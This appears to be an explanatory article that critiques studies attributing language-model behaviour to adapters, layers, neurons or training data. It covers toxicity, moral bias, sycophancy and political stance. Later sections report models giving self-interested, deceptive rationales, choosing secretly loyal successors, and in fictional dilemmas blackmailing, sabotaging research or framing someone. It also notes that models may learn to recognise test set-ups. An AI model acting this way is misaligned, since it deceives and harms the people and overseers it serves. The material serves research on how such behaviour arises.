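Size was a better guide to the importance of single ranks, though still an unreliable one. Suri and colleagues scored captions by their overlap in words with reference captions:

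| Ranks kept | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.056 |
| Smallest only | 0.056 |
| Largest only | 0.089 |
| 8 largest | 0.126 |
| All 16 | 0.126 |
| All except the largest | 0.132 |

On its own, the largest rank supplied almost half of the adapter's improvement, but removing it did no measurable harm (the slight rise is within the margin of error). It is therefore not necessary for the improvement, because the other ranks can replace it. Another network generated these adapters in a single step, so the pattern may differ in ordinary fine-tuning. Still, a large update in some layer is not enough to attribute a behaviour to that layer.

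### Subtracting what fine-tuning added

Removing an adapter takes a fine-tuned model back to its base. Researchers can also continue in the same direction, past the base model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights:

> *τ* = *θ*(fine-tuned) − *θ*(base)
>
> *θ*(new) = *θ*(base) + *λτ*

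Setting *λ* = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and *λ* = 0 gives the base model. A negative *λ* subtracts the fine-tuning change from the base model. For a matrix with a LoRA adapter, the task vector is (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

Ilharco and colleagues used subtraction to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They fine-tuned it on highly toxic online comments, calculated the task vector and subtracted it from the original model. They then rated 1,000 outputs with a toxicity classifier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better:

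| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |

The model in the last row produced no toxic text only because it could no longer produce sensible text. Subtracting the task vector, by contrast, did little harm to general performance.

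The random vector is a weak control, even though it had the same size as the task vector. A random change spread over hundreds of millions of weights does almost nothing, as the unchanged perplexity suggests. A better control would be to subtract a task vector obtained by fine-tuning on *non-toxic* comments from the same source. If this also lowered toxicity, the original reduction might have come from moving the model away from the style of online comments in general.

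Subtraction shows that a change in the weights can reduce a behaviour, but it doesn't show that the base model learned that behaviour from the same training. GPT-2 learned to write toxic text in pretraining, from different data. Subtraction works if some of the weights that fine-tuning changed also affect the model's existing toxicity.

Task vectors also contain more than the behaviour that researchers want to remove. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, tried to separate the part that a toxic task vector shares with other task vectors from the part that is unique to it. In each layer, a task vector is a matrix that can change the layer's output only along certain directions. Their method looks for output directions that all the task vectors in a collection have in common. With two vectors, it counts directions as common if they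 lie within about 23 degrees of each other. It then projects the toxic change *W* onto the common directions and subtracts the result:

> unique part = *W* − projection of *W* onto the common directions

Damirchi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on toxic text and compared the resulting change in its weights, called the toxic vector, with the changes in seven other fine-tuned versions, including models trained on physics and on instructions. Subtracting the whole toxic vector from the base model lowered its score on ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark, only from 79.1 to 73.1. Subtracting just the part not shared with the other versions lowered it to 32.1. This also reduced general abilities less. The average score on four other benchmarks was about 34, compared with 31.5 after subtracting the whole vector and 35.9 for the base model. Damirchi and colleagues think the shared part limits ordinary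 subtraction, because a model needs it for other tasks.

"Unique" here means absent from the comparison models, so what counts as unique depends on which models are chosen. Subtracting the toxic part did the most damage to other abilities when the researchers used only two task vectors to isolate it. Even with a larger collection, the unique part may include slang, short sentences or other features of the toxic data that physics texts lack. A comparison model trained on polite text from the same source would help remove these features.

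### Norm-following and norm-breaking adapters

A researcher can test the effect of one feature by training two adapters on the same situations with the same settings and varying only that feature. The difference between the two adapters should exclude the general effects of fine-tuning, such as a new answer format, which are present when either adapter is compared with the base model.

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Follow the Norm* to study how moral training data affect the reasons a model gives for its choices. They started with Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday situations, many from Reddit, with rules of thumb people wrote about them. They selected rules about fairness and cheating that more than 75% of annotators agreed with, and kept 2,894 examples for training. GPT-5 mini expanded each situation into a scenario of about 250 words. For the norm-breaking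 version, it also wrote an opposing rule and action for the same scenario.

The researchers trained one adapter on each version for LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B. All six adapters had a rank of 4 and an *α* of 8. Each model then wrote a rule and an action for 1,819 new scenarios, with and without its adapters. Another model judged whether the rule and action agreed with the dataset's norm:

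| Model | No adapter | Norm-following adapter | Norm-breaking adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 91.5% | 83.1% | 36.4% |
| Qwen | 95.1% | 82.9% | 49.7% |
| Pixtral | 53.9% | 65.8% | 33.3% |

The norm-following column shows why a pair of adapters is useful. Fine-tuning LLaMA on ordinary norms lowered its agreement with those norms by 8 points, perhaps because the short training examples led to vaguer answers. The norm-breaking adapter scored 55 points below the base model and 47 points below the norm-following adapter. The 47-point gap is a fairer estimate of the effect of the norm-breaking content.

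The main experiment used 100 dilemmas in which the model acts as an assistant and must choose between revealing and concealing something. In half, it discovers a secret its user is keeping from a partner, and in the rest, that an unqualified person was chosen over a qualified one. The model picks an action and gives a rationale. Two of the researchers, who did not know which version had produced each answer, sorted the rationales into four categories: compliance with rules, moral principle, strategic self-interest, and confused or contradictory.

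With a neutral prompt, LLaMA without an adapter cited rules in 40% of answers and moral principles in another 40%. With the norm-breaking adapter, 85% of its rationales were self-interested. In one example, the model without an adapter cited transparency and fairness as reasons to reveal that executives had interfered in an audit. With the norm-breaking adapter, it reported that the investigation had found no issues, to avoid "reputational damage".

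Qwen changed much less. It gave more self-interested rationales with the norm-breaking adapter, but about 70% of its rationales were still moral. Pixtral's share of self-interested rationales reached about 65%, but this figure is hard to interpret because more than half of its answers were confused or contradictory even without an adapter.

The researchers coded 180 answers per model, spread over nine combinations of adapter and prompt, so each percentage comes from about 20 answers. LLaMA's 85% is 17 out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64 to 95%. Qwen's 70% has an interval of roughly 48 to 85%. The gap between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance, since only 15% of LLaMA's rationales were moral in the same condition. The same data and settings therefore had different effects on different base models, so attributing the self-interest to the data alone would leave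 out the role of the base model.

The "self-interest" category was also broad. The coders' guide lists "protect the user" as one of its signs, so the category includes some answers that most people would call loyal. In another example, the adapted LLaMA lied to protect an employee who was using a company computer to mine cryptocurrency. It cited the employee's privacy and the risk to his reputation, not its own interests.

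### The same shift from a prompt

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the dilemmas with two other system prompts, which are instructions given to a model before a conversation. A positive prompt told the model that truth is the highest good and that it must expose deception. All of LLaMA's coded rationales then appealed to moral principles, even with the norm-breaking adapter switched on. A negative prompt told the model to protect its user, preserve itself and lie if necessary. With this prompt and no adapter, 85% of LLaMA's rationales were self-interested, the same share as with the norm-breaking adapter under the neutral prompt.

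The adapter was therefore sufficient to produce the shift but not necessary for it. LLaMA could already write self-interested rationales, and the adapter made them its default. Removing the adapter would restore the old default, but a different prompt could bring the rationales back.

The prompts may have mainly affected the wording. The positive prompt mentions justice, fairness and truth, which the coders' guide lists as signs of a moral rationale. The negative prompt tells the model to protect the user, which the guide lists under self-interest. A model that simply repeated its instructions would have scored almost perfectly. The neutral prompt contains none of these words, so the adapter's effect is better evidence of something the model had learned.

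### Tracing the rationales back to the training data

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to link the adapted models' language to particular features of the training data. They took a list of words associated with self-interest or concern for others and compared how often each word appeared in the training text and in the outputs. The rank correlations were between 0.81 and 0.90 for the norm-breaking adapters and between 0.76 and 0.86 for the norm-following adapters.

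These correlations are high, but common words tend to be common in any text about the same situations. A better test would also correlate the norm-breaking training text with the outputs of the *norm-following* adapter and the base model. Much lower correlations there would make the link convincing, but the paper reports only the matching pairs. There is some reason to doubt the link, because self-interested words appeared only 0.02 times per example in the norm-following training data but about 1.1 times per output from the norm-following LLaMA, compared with 2.3 from the norm-breaking version. Many of these words must have come from the base model or the scenarios.

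A second test used phrases that distinguish norm-breaking from norm-following text, such as "protect reputation". If the adapters passed on the differences in their data, the phrases that best distinguish the two training sets should also best distinguish the two sets of outputs. Instead, the rank correlation was about −0.7 in all three models, which, taken literally, means that phrases typical of norm-breaking training text were more typical of norm-following outputs.

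*Follow the Norm* counts this inversion as part of the evidence for a link, but taken at face value it is evidence against one. The inversion may also be a sign error. In the paper's word-count tables, the effect sizes compare norm-following with norm-breaking text for the training data, but the order is reversed for the outputs. If the phrase scores switched order in the same way, the real correlation would be about +0.7 and would support the link. Until someone checks this, the result isn't evidence for or against the link.

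Even a clear link would leave several possible explanations, because the two training sets differ in more than their norms. Both sets used the same scenarios, but the norm-breaking set had longer rules, averaging 24 words compared with 10, and longer actions, averaging 26 words compared with 7. The extra length is in these rules and actions, although the paper describes the norm-breaking scenarios as 2.3 times longer. The norm-breaking set also had a vocabulary 3.9 times as large. Words such as "protect", "minimize" and "avoid" appeared in 81.5% of its examples, compared with 0.8% of the norm-following examples.

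The instructions for writing the norm-breaking examples matter even more, because they required GPT-5 mini to justify behaviour as "strategic self-protection or reputation management". The training text therefore stated the self-interested rationales directly, and the models did not infer them from examples of unfairness. With the adapters, the models did more than copy, since they applied this reasoning from Reddit situations to an assistant's choices at work. But the experiment cannot show that learning to break norms makes a model self-interested. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effects of style from those of norms.

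Four adapters could separate the norm from the reason for following or breaking it. For example, the training data might include these responses to receiving too much change in a shop, all of similar length:

| Reason | Follows the norm | Breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | Return the money, because the cashier may have to replace it | Keep the money, and give it to someone who needs it more |
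| Self-protection | Return the money, because the cashier may report you later | Keep the money, and say nothing to avoid an awkward scene |

If the self-protective reasons in the data caused the shift in *Follow the Norm*, both adapters in the bottom row should produce self-interested rationales. If breaking norms caused it, both adapters in the right-hand column should produce them.

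## Swapping activations between a model and its fine-tuned version

Companies usually release a fine-tuned model as a complete set of new weights, with no adapter to switch off. If they also release the base model, researchers can still compare the two by patching, which means running both models on the same prompt, copying some activations from one run into the other, and measuring how the answer changes. This is possible because both models have the same layers, heads and neurons, so an activation from one fits into the same place in the other.

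Replacing activations in the fine-tuned model with the base model's tests whether the fine-tuned behaviour requires the changes fine-tuning made to those activations. The reverse swap tests whether those changes are enough to produce the behaviour in the base model.

A behaviour can pass one test and fail the other. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, ran both tests on 12 fine-tuned behaviours in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They swapped the key–value cache, the stored vectors through which attention reads earlier tokens. "Original" here means the model before their fine-tuning, which was already a chat assistant:

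| | Fine-tuned model needs its own cache | Fine-tuned model does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Cache is enough for the original model | Replying in German, refusing harmless requests, sycophancy, misalignment | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| Cache is not enough | Misalignment in Qwen, if the patch omits the last token of the prompt | Writing JSON, converting spelling into sounds |

"Misalignment" means giving harmful answers to ordinary questions after training on something narrower, such as bad medical advice. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Giving the original the fine-tuned model's entire cache raised its rate to 4.8%. Much of the effect came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat format, which were identical in every training example. Models fine-tuned more aggressively seemed to depend less on their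 cache.

### The Knobe effect before and after fine-tuning

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman whose decision had a side effect. People were more likely to think the chairman had caused the side effect intentionally if it was harmful than if it was helpful, according to *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023). This asymmetry is called the Knobe effect.

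Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for it in the base and fine-tuned versions of three models. They used 80 short scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring either way. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally. Each model rated every scenario 283 times, to match the number of people in an earlier study. The gap is the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones:

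| | Base: harmful | Base: helpful | Base: gap | Fine-tuned: harmful | Fine-tuned: helpful | Fine-tuned: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |

For comparison, 22 people in another study rated 20 of these scenarios, averaging 7.62 and 4.47, a gap of 3.15. Fine-tuning brought the models' gaps closer to the human one but also raised their ratings of helpful side effects by 1.2 to 2.8 points, to well above the human average. Models of other sizes also showed gaps after fine-tuning, from 1.70 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama to 6.07 in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

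Raimondi and colleagues then replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the base model's at each layer in turn. At the most effective layer, the gap fell to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma. They conclude that fine-tuning introduces the bias and that the bias is located in a small set of middle-to-late layers.

### What a whole-layer patch replaces

Replacing the residual stream after layer *l* discards all the changes that fine-tuning made to the computation up to that point, not only those in layer *l*:

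> patched model = base layers 1 to *l*, then fine-tuned layers *l* + 1 to the last

Patching at the last layer leaves the fine-tuned model contributing only the final step, which turns the residual stream into token scores. The patched model is almost the base model, which has hardly any gap, so patching at some layer was bound to give a small gap wherever in the network the bias arises.

Suppose each of a fine-tuned model's 32 layers adds 0.05 to the gap, for a total of 1.60, and the base model has no gap. Patching in the base model's activations at layer *l* leaves a gap of 0.05 × (32 − *l*), which is 1.20 at layer 8, 0.40 at layer 24 and zero at layer 32. Patching layer 32 alone therefore eliminates the bias, even though every layer contributed equally to it.

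In the real models, the gap was already low when activations were patched well before the final layer. Raimondi and colleagues chose such layers for further tests: layer 11 in Llama, 15 in Mistral and 19 in Gemma. In Llama, this means that about two thirds of the fine-tuned layers produce little of the gap when they receive base activations, so the gap depends on something that fine-tuning changed in the first third. That fits poorly with a bias located in the middle-to-late layers. Activations on harmful and helpful scenarios do differ most in those layers, which is the evidence for locating the bias there, but such differences accumulate in the residual stream and can be largest long after the layer where they began.

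The figure of 0.00 also warrants some caution, because Raimondi and colleagues report only the gap after patching, and a model that rated every act 5 would also have a gap of zero. They chose the best layer using the same 80 scenarios, which may explain why the patched Llama and Mistral have smaller gaps than their base models.

To check for wider damage, they ran four standard benchmarks and found "only minor regressions around 1%". That describes the averages. These are Mistral's scores, in per cent:

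| Benchmark | Base | Fine-tuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.8 | 80.1 | 79.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 61.3 | 56.3 | 59.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.5 | 53.4 | 59.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common false beliefs) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 46.1 |

The patch lowered Mistral's TruthfulQA score by 9.8 points, about three quarters of what fine-tuning had gained. Improvements on MMLU and HellaSwag nearly offset this loss in the average, but they also moved the scores back towards the base model's. Llama and Gemma each lost about four fifths of their fine-tuning gain on MMLU. The patch reverses much of what fine-tuning changed, including the Knobe effect.

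In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) draws a similar conclusion from patches in the other direction. He copied whole layers from the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B into its base model and tested 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Middle layers made the preferred responses more likely, while late layers had little effect. This pattern is strange if the patch replaced the entire stream, because patching the last layer should then make the base model behave almost like the fine-tuned one. A larger effect from the middle layers would exceed the whole difference between the two models, so some of it would have to come from mixing them.

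### Lower and upper layers that depend on each other

There are two ways to explain why the gap disappears when Llama's upper layers receive base activations. The lower layers may produce the gap, or the upper layers may produce it but only from input that the fine-tuned lower layers have prepared. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, separates such cases by testing all four combinations of lower and upper layers. For the Knobe gap in Llama, three of the four are known, at least roughly:

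| | Base upper layers | Fine-tuned upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base lower layers | 0.24 | close to 0 |
| Fine-tuned lower layers | unknown | 1.60 |

Raimondi and colleagues did not run the reverse patch. If it gave a gap near 1.60, the changes in the lower layers would be enough to produce the effect. A gap near 0.24 would mean that the effect needs both halves and should not be attributed to either alone.

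Zhou's results suggest that the second outcome is a real possibility. In five pairs of base and chat models, he found the first token on which the two versions disagreed and measured how strongly each combination of their lower and upper layers favoured the chat model's choice. Replacing the base model's upper layers with the chat model's raised this score by 2.44 when the lower layers also came from the chat model, but by only 0.76 when they came from the base model. The upper layers lost about two thirds of their effect without their usual input. However, the upper layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama trained on mathematics, had about the same effect on base activations (3.43) as on their own (3.28).

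### Patches that could locate the bias

A narrower patch would keep the fine-tuned stream and replace only what one layer adds to it:

> stream after layer *l* = fine-tuned stream before layer *l* + what layer *l* adds in the base model

*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) makes the same distinction within one model. Patching a whole block's output overwrites the accumulated result of all computation up to that point, whereas patching the block's attention or feed-forward output replaces only what that component adds. In the invented example, the narrower patch would lower the gap by 0.05 at every layer, correctly showing that the bias is evenly spread. If the bias were concentrated in a few layers, patching those layers would remove most of it, but patching the same number of random layers would not.

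Patching could also be limited to certain tokens. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how fine-tuning affects judgements of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In the two models he traced, the effect of fine-tuning transferred when he patched activations at the tokens after the text, from about the middle layers onwards, but not when he patched the text's own tokens. A similar test on the Knobe scenarios could patch the tokens of Bill's story and those of the question separately, to help show whether fine-tuning changes how the model represents the story or how it uses that representation to answer.

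Even a narrow activation patch can pick out the wrong component, because a head that fine-tuning never altered may still produce a different output if its input differs between the two models. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (*Weight Patching*, 2026) therefore copy the weights of a single head or neuron from the fine-tuned model into the base model, without changing the prompt. They use this method to look for the components in which fine-tuning stored the ability to follow instructions, rather than those that only pass the signal on.

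*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) comes closest to a full test on a social behaviour. It studies sycophancy in multiple-choice questions, where a user adds a remark such as "I think the answer is B" when B is wrong. In Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, the final stage of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, makes these remarks more influential. The researchers ran the versions from before and after this stage on the same prompts and swapped only their attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one, in six middle layers. This moved the remarks' influence on each version 61 to 73% of the way to its level in the other.

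They also set pass marks in advance and tried random sets of six layers. In Tulu, some of the first random sets did about as well as the chosen layers, and all of those sets included layer 17. That layer contains a head important for this behaviour, so the difference can also act through it. They then drew 20 new sets for each model that avoided layers already implicated, and none moved the behaviour by as much as 30%. This is fairly good evidence that the six layers matter, but not that they are the only ones that do.

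### Whether the bias was missing from the base model

The claim that fine-tuning introduces the Knobe effect also depends on the base models' ratings, which may be nearly arbitrary. Their average over 40 scenarios had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points between runs. If the ratings within a run are independent, the standard deviation for a single scenario is about 0.6 × √40, or 3.8 points, compared with 3.2 for whole numbers drawn at random from 0 to 10. Shared sampling settings may explain some of the spread, but if the ratings were nearly arbitrary, they would hide any bias the base models had. The gaps in Llama and Gemma are small but too large to be sampling noise over 283 runs, so a weak form of the effect may have existed before fine-tuning.

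A simple check would be to ask the base models about acts that are plainly deliberate or plainly accidental. If they rate both kinds about the same on the 0 to 10 scale, the missing Knobe effect is little evidence of what they learned in pretraining.

Gupta and colleagues ran into this problem with sycophancy. Most of their base models could barely answer questions in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In that format, fine-tuning seemed to make four models more sycophantic. When the researchers asked the questions in plain text, which base models can process, the increase vanished or reversed in three of the four. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a user's hint, was also enough to make it follow hints in chat format. By analogy, a Knobe effect that appears after fine-tuning need not come from moral content in the fine-tuning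 data.

Other studies find that fine-tuning mostly adjusts mechanisms formed in pretraining. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning. The ten strongest heads in the late layers had almost identical effects in the two versions (0.117 and 0.118), but the components that carry the user's stated opinion were stronger after fine-tuning.

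Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, reached a similar conclusion about stereotypes by patching activations in both directions. They compared the probabilities a model assigns to pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". They added noise to the word "Italy", which disrupts the stereotype, and restored the undisturbed activations at one point in the network. In three pairs of small models, activations from the other version restored the preference about as well as the model's own. Fine-tuning changed the strength of the stereotypes only modestly. Stereotypes about professions, for example, strengthened by 14% in OLMo 2 and weakened by 9% in Llama 3.2.

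Comparing the probabilities of two sentences doesn't require a model to follow instructions, so it is a fairer way to test a base model than asking it for a number. The same method would work for the Knobe effect, with sentences in which Bill harms or helps people "intentionally" or "unintentionally".

### Political neurons and spillover between topics

*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* patches individual neurons instead of whole layers. It compares the left-leaning and right-leaning versions described earlier and gives every feed-forward neuron a score for each of the six topics, which are crime, economy, gender, immigration, race and science:

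> score = √(average over tokens of [activation in the right-leaning version − activation in the left-leaning version]²)

Squaring removes the sign, so the score measures how much a neuron differs between the versions, not whether it pushes answers to the left or the right. The researchers kept the highest-scoring 5% of neurons for each topic. The general neurons, which were selected for all six topics, made up 4.35% of all neurons. The rest of those selected for each topic, the "topic-specific" neurons, made up 0.65%.

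Those two figures add up to 5% because that was the cut-off, so they don't measure how much of the network handles politics. They do show that 87% of each list was common to all six topics. The shared neurons may handle political stance in general, but the score also favours neurons with large activations, and most of the selected neurons were in the top layers. One test would be to train a formal and a casual version of the same model and check whether comparing them selects many of the same neurons. The label "topic-specific" is also too strong, because it excludes only neurons on all six lists. A neuron that appears for every topic except science counts as specific to each of the other five.

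The researchers then patched activations from a right-leaning version into the original model while it wrote its answers. The original leaned left on almost every topic. Patching the general neurons moved it to the right across topics, whereas patching topic-specific neurons mainly affected the topic they came from. This is evidence that the selected activations are enough to shift a model's stance. But the general set is nearly seven times as large, which could explain some of its broader effect, and the researchers describe no comparison with patching random neurons.

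It does include that comparison in its last experiment, which tests whether the general neurons are responsible for spillover. Spillover is the change in stance on the five topics that the model was *not* trained on:

> spillover = √(average over the other five topics of [stance after training − stance before]²)

Stance runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The researchers trained each model on right-leaning answers about one topic, either normally or with some neurons frozen so that training could not change them. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

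| Training topic | Normal training | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The paper reports a 20% reduction in spillover, which matches a drop of about 0.2 on the spillover scale in three of the four models, including this one. As a share of the original spillover, the reduction was 33 to 40% across the four models. Individual results are noisy, since freezing random neurons raised spillover for race by 0.2, but freezing the general neurons reduced spillover for every topic in every model.

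About two thirds of the spillover in Llama remained, so other neurons must be able to produce it. Raising the cut-off from 5% to 25% only adds neurons to the frozen set, yet average spillover in Llama rose from 0.42 to 0.58. If the general neurons simply held the model's overall political stance, freezing them along with others should have reduced spillover at least as much. Perhaps the remaining neurons learned the same function when training could not change the frozen ones.

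The political study supports a more precise attribution than the Knobe study because its researchers controlled the training data and compared the frozen neurons with random ones. In the Knobe study, Raimondi and colleagues compared finished models that developers had fine-tuned on many kinds of data, and their patch replaced up to half the network's computation at once in the benchmark tests. Each study also patched in only one direction. Patching activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model would test whether the Knobe gap appears there, and restoring the original activations of the general neurons in a right-leaning version of the political model would test whether its answers move back to the left.

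## Retraining without part of the data

Removing training data, unlike removing a component, means training the model again. In a data ablation, researchers keep the architecture, the training settings and the test the same, remove one source of text, and compare the results:

> effect of source *S* = average of *M*(models trained on all the data) − average of *M*(models trained without *S*)

*M* is again a score for the model's answers. The averages are over training runs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data.

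### What takes the place of the removed text

If a researcher removes 10 billion tokens of Reddit posts from a 100-billion-token corpus and trains on the rest, the new model has had less training as well as no Reddit. If she repeats other documents to get back to 100 billion, every other source gains weight. If she adds new text, she is comparing Reddit with that text. None of these options is neutral, and neither is any value a researcher might substitute for the output of a neuron she removes.

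Removing a source also raises the share of every other source, which is easy to overlook. If the removed source made up a share *s* of the data, the other shares each grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). This problem arose in *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which used 18,749 examples to teach models to refuse harmful requests and carry out harmless ones, using tools such as web search. Of these examples, 4,010 came from two public collections of ordinary tool use. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B without the public examples, it refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

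Dropping the 4,010 public examples also raised the share of everything else in the training data, including the refusals, by 27%. The researchers attribute the change in refusal rates to the smaller share of harmless requests, though something in the public examples might instead have taught the model to comply. Replacing those examples with the same number of other harmless ones would test the researchers' explanation. If the refusal rates returned to their earlier levels, the proportions would be responsible rather than anything particular to those two collections.

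### Repeated runs and the stage of training

Two models trained on the same data with different seeds will not score exactly the same. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 corpora, with three seeds each. At one billion parameters, the largest size, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points of accuracy for some corpora on most tasks. With one run per corpus, the difference between two such models has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points, so a 3-point effect could easily be chance. Averaging three runs per corpus reduces that standard deviation to 1.6 points.

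Researchers also have to decide which training stage to remove the text from and after which stage to test the model. If they remove text only from the fine-tuning data, similar text may remain in the pretraining data. Fine-tuning can also hide or reverse a difference that pretraining produced.

### Removing and adding text about AI

People have written a lot about AI systems that deceive or harm their makers, and models learn from this text before developers train them to act as AI assistants. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text makes models behave worse. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents in a late stage of pretraining called "midtraining".

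For one model, the researchers used a blocklist to remove text about AI in general and text that portrays intelligent non-human characters negatively, such as HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating randomly chosen documents from the rest. They trained two other models on the full corpus plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training. The AI behaved badly in one set of synthetic documents and well in the other.

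The test consisted of 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, but the researchers wrote none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks. Before any fine-tuning, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

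| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 and 18 points, which is evidence that ordinary text about AI contributes to misaligned choices. It is weaker evidence that *negative* portrayals cause them, because the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable text. The list flags almost a tenth of the data, so it probably also removes many pages that mention AI only in passing. Removing the same amount of text about some other technology would be a useful control.

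Adding documents about misaligned AI tests the effect of negative portrayals more directly, and that effect was small. The rate rose by 6 points on the article questions and did not rise on the textbook questions. Adding documents about aligned AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to questions the documents did not cover. Adding these documents and also removing the ordinary text about AI gave about the same result as adding the documents alone, so the effect of removing a source depends on what else is in the corpus.

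Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition. Their error bars show variation between eight versions of the prompt, not between training runs. A fall of 36 points is very unlikely to be due to the random seed, but this is less certain for a rise of 6 points.

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the full corpus still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given documents about aligned AI. But the model given documents about misaligned AI was now *less* misaligned than the one trained on the full corpus, so the measured effect of those documents depends on whether the model is tested before or after fine-tuning.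 Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

The timing of the documents also mattered. Some models were trained on them only during midtraining or in a short extra stage at the end, and so received about a tenth as many. Before fine-tuning, these late additions changed the misalignment rate more than documents spread over all of training. After fine-tuning, this advantage disappeared, at least for documents about aligned AI. The rate was then 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout and 15.2% for the one trained on them in the extra stage. A document's effect depends on when the model is trained on it, and removing it from the last 1% of training may matter more than removing it from the first 1%.

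### Training on cases like the test

When the training data resemble the test, a better score may reflect only familiarity with that kind of case. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a clear example at Anthropic. In fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to reach its goals. The researchers fine-tuned it on different sets of data and measured how often it did such things:

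| Training set | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers produced the responses with more ethical reasoning by giving Claude an extra instruction, for example to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty, which they deleted before training. The model makes an acceptable choice in both versions, so the gap between 15% and 3% comes from how the responses are written. Results were similar when each set had exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the gap.

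The researchers also ran an automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the much smaller advice set produced the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

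A likely explanation is that a model can do well on the test by learning to recognise the set-up, in which an AI has a strong goal and an obvious chance to cheat. Learning to behave well in that set-up may not change anything else. In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma, so a model trained on them has to apply something more general to pass the test.

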